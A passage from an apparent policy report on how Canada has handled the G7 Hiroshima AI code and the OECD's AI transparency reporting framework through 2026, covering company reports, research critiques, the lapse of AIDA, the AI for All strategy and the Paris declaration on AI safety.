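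But much of this detail concerns ordinary software security. TELUS Digital's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists ten kinds of software test in its answer on testing, but none specific to AI models, such as checks for bias or invented facts. Bogen and colleagues note that the company marked several sections not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

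The wording is also odd for a company describing its own work. TELUS Digital writes that it "appears to have" a comprehensive approach to risk, and that one of its practices "likely includes" consideration of systemic risks. This phrasing suggests that whoever drafted the answers was summarizing policy documents without firsthand knowledge of the work. The answers are therefore evidence of written policies more than of daily practice.

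OpenText, a business software company in Waterloo, Ontario, announced that it had joined the framework on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 came out. Its press release (OpenText, 2026) described the framework as a way for organizations to "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code. That description is generous, because the framework is a questionnaire and nobody verifies the answers. The OECD published OpenText's report on 2 October, along with reports from Cohere, League (a health technology company) and TELUS, which was reporting for the second time.

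Cohere's participation matters most for judging how the G7 code applies in Canada, because it develops its own large language models and is the kind of company the code was written for. Both Canadian reports from 2025 came from a single telecommunications group, so for its first year and a half the framework had no Canadian report from such a developer.

### Comparing the reports with Canada's signatories

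By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organizations. The table shows the Canadian organizations and five large American developers.

| Organization | Report published in 2025 | Report published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TELUS | 11 April | 2 October |
| TELUS Digital | 28 May | None |
| Cohere | None | 2 October |
| League | None | 2 October |
| OpenText | None | 2 October |
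| Amazon | 31 October | None |
| Anthropic | 15 April | 2 October |
| Google | 18 April | 2 October (apparently) |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 2 October |
| OpenAI | 15 April | 2 October |

ISED's list of signatories to the Canadian code had 46 names in June 2026. At least three of them, TELUS, OpenText and Cohere, have also reported to the OECD. Most signatories are Canadian, and only five Canadian organizations have reported, so the large majority of signatories have not.

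None of the five American developers was on the June list, although all five have publicly reported their practices to the OECD at least once. One reason may be that a single OECD report reaches readers in every G7 country. The Canadian code would also commit them to specific measures, such as third-party audits before release, while a company can complete an OECD report without adopting any new practice.

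Amazon pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0 but had not done so by 30 November. Amazon and TELUS Digital were among nine organizations that reported in 2025 and whose latest reports were more than a year old. The OECD still displayed these reports, so a customer comparing suppliers should check the dates.

A government's attention may have a large effect on how many organizations report. No French organization reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Canada held the presidency in 2025, when the only Canadian reports were two from the TELUS group.

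### What researchers learned from the reports

The OECD analysed the first 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). It later described the study as covering 25 reports, but that is the number of reports it published in all of 2025. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks affecting society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies selling to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools.

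In its press release on the study, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The study can't establish that, because it relies on companies' own descriptions, which the OECD had not verified.

Bogen and colleagues, writing for Brookings, took a more critical view. They reviewed all 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 responses to a survey of people in the AI field, and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers could easily find that one had reported on a particular model and the other on company-wide practices.

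Even the detailed reports were hard to verify. Organizations described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. About a third relied heavily on links to other websites, which can change after a report is published. TELUS's report has several of the same weaknesses, which are not unique to Canadian companies.

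About half the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Fewer than half of even the 17 organizations on the task force that helped develop it had reported. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts. They also want organizations to identify which parts of a report an outsider has audited.

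Version 2.0 adopts several of their recommendations, including separate questions for different roles and more structured answers. It still has a large gap, identified in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The OECD doesn't ask organizations which AI risks they face or which risk each safeguard is meant to address. A bank could tick the box for having its own risk classification and describe the committee that maintains it without mentioning fraud.

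Saeri and colleagues examined 539 public documents, such as annual reports and AI policies, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, and coded them against a list of 24 AI risks. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. For the 1,000 largest, they estimated the share at 62%. Of the top 100, 71 reported some kind of safeguard but rarely connected it to a specific risk.

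These figures describe corporate disclosure in general. The researchers did not score OECD reports, and they collected nearly all the documents before version 2.0 existed. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. They propose that every large company report on a few common risks, then on others that match its sector and its role in AI, so a bank, for example, would have to cover fraud.

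Participants value the reports for other reasons. Several told the OECD that preparing one had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. University of Tokyo researchers heard much the same when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organizations for *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*. Some companies also used their reports to inform business customers or to show that they were ready for regulation. These organizations all chose to take part, so a reluctant company may gain less. The internal benefits are still plausible, and they don't depend on outsiders reading the report.

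The OECD argues that flexibility encourages participation. Its loose definition of advanced AI allowed small teams and frontier developers to use the same questionnaire, and stricter requirements might have put some of them off. When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from reporting and lead them to compete over appearances, since a company that admits a weakness could score worse than one that hides it.

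That is a good argument against league tables, but a weaker one against asking companies to name their risks. TELUS could name inaccurate answers as a risk of its support tool and describe its safeguard against them without being ranked against other companies.

The OECD planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. By the end of November, 16 of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had reported again, so researchers can begin to compare their answers from one year to the next.

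## What the Canadian government has done since 2023

ISED wrote the Canadian code as a temporary measure. In October 2023 Mark Schaan, the official who had described Canada's part in the G7 talks, told MPs that it was "a bridge between now and when regulation will be in place". The code's general headings matched those in ISED's companion document on AIDA. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Schaan said that companies that signed would be well prepared when the rules took effect. They never did, and the government has since put more effort into AI adoption and new international talks than into either code.

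### How AIDA failed

Besides AIDA, Bill C-27 contained a rewrite of the federal privacy law for businesses. The House of Commons industry committee was still examining the bill at the end of 2024. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. This ended the session, and C-27 died with the other government bills that had not passed. MPs never voted AIDA down, but Mark Carney, who became prime minister in March 2025, did not reintroduce it.

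In October 2023, ISED told firms on its web page for the Canadian code to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. By June 2026, it had deleted that phrase and simply told organizations to apply them. The measures are the same, but the code was meant as a stopgap and now has no successor. ISED still recommends many of the measures for "high-impact AI systems", a term from AIDA.

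The failure of AIDA also gave companies less reason to sign the code. In 2023 a company could use the code to prepare for legal duties. Now signing gets it a place on a public list and some practical guidance. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, lists several laws that already apply to AI, including the federal privacy act, the Copyright Act and the Criminal Code. None of those three requires red-teaming or an audit before release. A signatory that quietly stopped doing either would break a public promise but probably no law, unless it misled its customers about it.

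### Signatories since March 2025

ISED reported 46 signatories in both March 2025 and June 2026. In the June briefing, officials also called the guide for managers "recently released", although it was fifteen months old, so they may have copied the passage from an earlier note. Even so, the number matched ISED's public list.

Growth therefore stopped within about two months of AIDA's death. The lost incentive could explain this, but so could a change of government or less recruiting by ISED. The figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

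The code's 46 signatories are a varied group that includes three AI research institutes, a business lobby group (the Council of Canadian Innovators), a charity for people with sight loss (CNIB) and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. Such organizations can follow the measures for managers, but the most demanding measures are for developers. ISED counts more than 3,500 Canadian firms that develop AI models, tools and applications. The number of signatories is small by comparison, even allowing for the many firms whose specialized products fall outside the code's scope.

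### Canada's G7 presidency in 2025

Canada held the G7 presidency in the year the reporting framework opened, which gave it a good chance to strengthen the G7 code. It chose instead to focus on getting businesses and governments to use AI.

The G7 leaders issued their *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (2025) when they met at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June. Its four headline commitments concern public services, small and medium-sized businesses, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. The Hiroshima Process appears in the annex, a "roadmap" for AI adoption. The leaders planned to "leverage the outcomes" of the process to foster trust, and to turn shared principles into practical tools for smaller firms.

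The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 AI commitments at the 2025 Kananaskis summit, up from six at Hiroshima in 2023 and 25 at Apulia in 2024. They made up 36% of the summit's total. The shift away from AI risks is more significant than the increase in number. When Canada previously hosted, at Charlevoix in 2018, 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. The group describes the 2025 shift as deliberate.

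Digital ministers were more specific when they met in Montréal on 9 December. In the G7's *2025 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration*, they did three things that bear on the Hiroshima Process:

- They presented a toolkit for small and medium-sized businesses deploying AI as building on the process.
- They recognized that the reporting framework supports trust "through voluntary actions by AI providers", and noted "the interest in its continued uptake".
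- They encouraged the OECD to publish guidance that would help readers understand the reports.

The ministers did not call on any company to report or to follow the G7 code, and they did not propose checking the answers. They issued a second document that day, the G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which sets out practical ways to help smaller firms adopt AI faster.

The toolkit extends the Hiroshima Process, because the G7 code is for developers and most businesses only use AI. A company like Red River Assistant, the invented Winnipeg firm, would find the toolkit more useful than instructions on protecting model weights. But the toolkit does not hold developers to the 2023 commitments.

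In Paris in May 2026, G7 ministers acknowledged a reporting framework "advanced by Italy's 2024 and Canada's 2025 G7 presidencies", according to the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026). Canada owes part of this credit to timing, since Italy's presidency had commissioned the framework and the OECD opened it five weeks into Canada's. The clearest contribution on record during Canada's presidency is the request for more readable reports. Version 2.0, with its tick boxes, makes answers easier to compare, but nothing shows that the request led to the new format.

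### The dispute over compulsory reporting

Four days before the leaders issued their statement, da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) made a more ambitious proposal. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, they urged the government to use its presidency to strengthen the reporting framework. All three are policy researchers, two of them at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Waterloo.

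In 2023 the G7 governments agreed to develop tools to help organizations "stay accountable" for the code's actions. Da Mota and colleagues argue that a questionnaire alone doesn't do this, because an organization that gives false answers or describes poor practices is still recognized under the Hiroshima name. The OECD can remove such an organization, but that helps only if someone else finds the errors.

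They proposed two changes. First, G7 members would press governments to make reporting compulsory for organizations that develop or deploy AI in their territory. A government could do this by law or by making a report a condition of public contracts and funding. It could also run its own compulsory framework, if it was compatible with the OECD's. Second, the G7 would create a council drawn from different interested groups to assess the reports. The council would publish the best practices it found and recommend changes to the questionnaire and the G7 code.

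That same week, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence, had taken a different position. According to da Mota and colleagues, he said Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone. TECHNATION's *TECH7 2025 Joint Declaration* (2025), from technology associations in the G7 countries, also calls for coordinated government action amid "global fragmentation" and lists faster AI adoption and responsible AI governance among its six priorities.

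There are reasonable arguments for this position. Most leading developers are outside Canada, and a company facing a duty only in Canada might launch its products there later or invest elsewhere. Participants in ISED's 2023 consultation raised a similar fear about investors. A voluntary framework can also attract companies that would fight a compulsory one. Da Mota and colleagues themselves say that no other transparency initiative has comparable support from states and companies, especially from the United States and its developers. Making the framework compulsory could put that support at risk.

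But this argument applies mainly to a Canadian law that no other country adopts. If the whole G7 adopted the requirement, Canada would not be acting alone, though persuading the United States would be very hard. The argument is weakest against conditions on public contracts, because Canada can ask its own suppliers for a report without any foreign partner, and the OECD estimates that the report takes three or four hours.

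Compulsory reporting would also achieve little without the council. When asked about its sources of training data, TELUS named none, and the OECD accepted the answer. A legal duty to submit would have produced the same report. Of the two proposals, assessment is more likely to improve what outsiders learn.

The G7 adopted neither in Montréal. The OECD has since done some of the work intended for the council. It has revised the questionnaire and analysed the reports as a group, but it still doesn't assess individual answers.

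### AI for All

Carney's government launched AI for All, its national AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. In the announcement, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised stronger protection for personal information, an online safety regime for users of social media and chatbots, and greater AI transparency. The accounting body CPA Ontario points out that the strategy does not mention a standalone AI law to replace AIDA. The law firm Blakes expected the government to reform privacy and online safety law without comprehensive AI legislation.

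ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* contains several plans that overlap with the two codes:

- The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, receives another $50 million to track emerging risks, carry out research and conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models.
- The government will work on ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarking.
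- A Canada Trusted AI Certification program will help people identify trustworthy products.
- The Standards Council of Canada receives renewed funding for its AI work, including support for testing and certification based on standards.

ISED does not connect any of these plans to the codes. Its chapters on safety and on international partnerships do not mention the Hiroshima Process, the reporting framework or the Canadian code. ISED lists the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and the creation of GPAI as past examples of Canadian leadership on AI governance. Its closest reference to the G7 code is a remark that France, during its G7 presidency, is coordinating with Canada on AI governance. Six days earlier, G7 ministers had called the reporting framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent.

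On this evidence, the strategy takes no account of the G7 code. It doesn't replace the code either, because it contains no competing commitments for developers of advanced AI. Officials also left the Hiroshima Process out of the minister's June briefing, although they described the Canadian code and listed the G7 among several international forums.

The certification program could matter most to companies that have signed the Canadian code. Neither ISED nor the OECD checks whether participants do what they say, so a certificate from an independent assessor could provide some of the missing verification. The strategy gives no certification criteria, so it is too early to know whether it will. Red River could reuse its risk framework and monitoring records if ISED based the criteria on the code's measures, but otherwise the firm would have a third set of expectations to meet.

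AI for All also gives the government more bargaining power. Ottawa plans to be an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology companies, set up a $500 million fund that can take stakes in AI firms, and spend a further $700 million on affordable computing power for smaller businesses. Da Mota and colleagues would make reporting a condition of contracts and funding like these, but the strategy's actions on all three include no such condition.

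The strategy favours smaller partnerships abroad. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to share AI models and infrastructure and set common evaluation standards. Those standards could eventually help people compare developers' claims under the G7 code, but ISED presents the alliance chiefly as a way to reduce dependence on dominant technology companies. ISED also counts 11 recent economic and defence agreements that cover AI.

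### The G7 talks of autumn 2026

By September the government was talking much more about the dangers of AI. Carney suggested a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for risks to the financial system. On 22 September Solomon said he had discussed the idea with G7 counterparts that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised AI safety with G20 countries the previous Friday.

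As Solomon described it, the international board would evaluate AI models before their release. That goes well beyond the G7 code, under which developers arrange their own testing and don't have to give governments early warning. The published account of Solomon's remarks doesn't mention the Hiroshima Process. The proposal could replace part of the code's approach, but it is still only an idea under discussion.

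Canada took part in an online meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models (the most capable ones). 春夏冬 (2026), drawing on the Japanese government's translation, reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the ministers took the Hiroshima Process and their own May declaration as the foundation for closer cooperation. They discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information on risks and incidents.

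The chair listed the reporting framework among existing work that governments could use, along with standards bodies, an OECD working party and the international network of AI measurement and evaluation bodies. One option for improving coordination was a high-level group that would help connect four existing G7 groups in a fast-moving crisis. Those four already deal with parts of the subject, from cybersecurity to financial supervision.

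The group would have a more modest role than Solomon's board, because it would coordinate governments rather than test models. The ministers did not decide to create the group, and the statement was the chair's own summary, which carries less weight than a declaration that every member has approved.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November in Paris, Canada signed a declaration on AI safety and security with other governments and several AI companies. The signatories name the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for their cooperation. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks", but don't mention the G7 code or the reporting framework by name.

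Some of its commitments for developers are new.

| Subject | Paris declaration | G7 code | Canadian code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Capabilities, limitations and known risks | A report on each significant new release | Capabilities and limitations of public systems |
| Outside evaluation | Support for qualified independent evaluators where appropriate | Independent external testing | Third-party audits before public release |
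| Shutdown | Fail-safe mechanisms, including during training and internal use | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| Incidents | Signatories recognize the value of timely sharing between companies and governments | Sharing with industry, governments, civil society and academia | A database of reported incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels | No specific provision | No specific provision |

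The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, readers could see the test results that most reports to the OECD lack.

Support for the Paris declaration is uneven. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Cohere. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Even on the longer list, only four of the seven G7 countries signed. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Scott, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but none of them had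 joined the Canadian code by June.

In both governments' texts, the signatories call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version adds "verification", which the reporting framework has never included.

Scott found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, and the headline of Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* raises the same doubt. On 18 November, nine days after signing, Prime Minister Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

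The hardest commitment for Canada to meet may be the signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. AIDA would have given a minister powers over high-impact systems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute does research and evaluates models, but AI for All's plans for it include no power to make companies comply. Unless Parliament gives that power to the institute or another body, Canada will have to rely on developers' cooperation, as it already does under the Canadian code.
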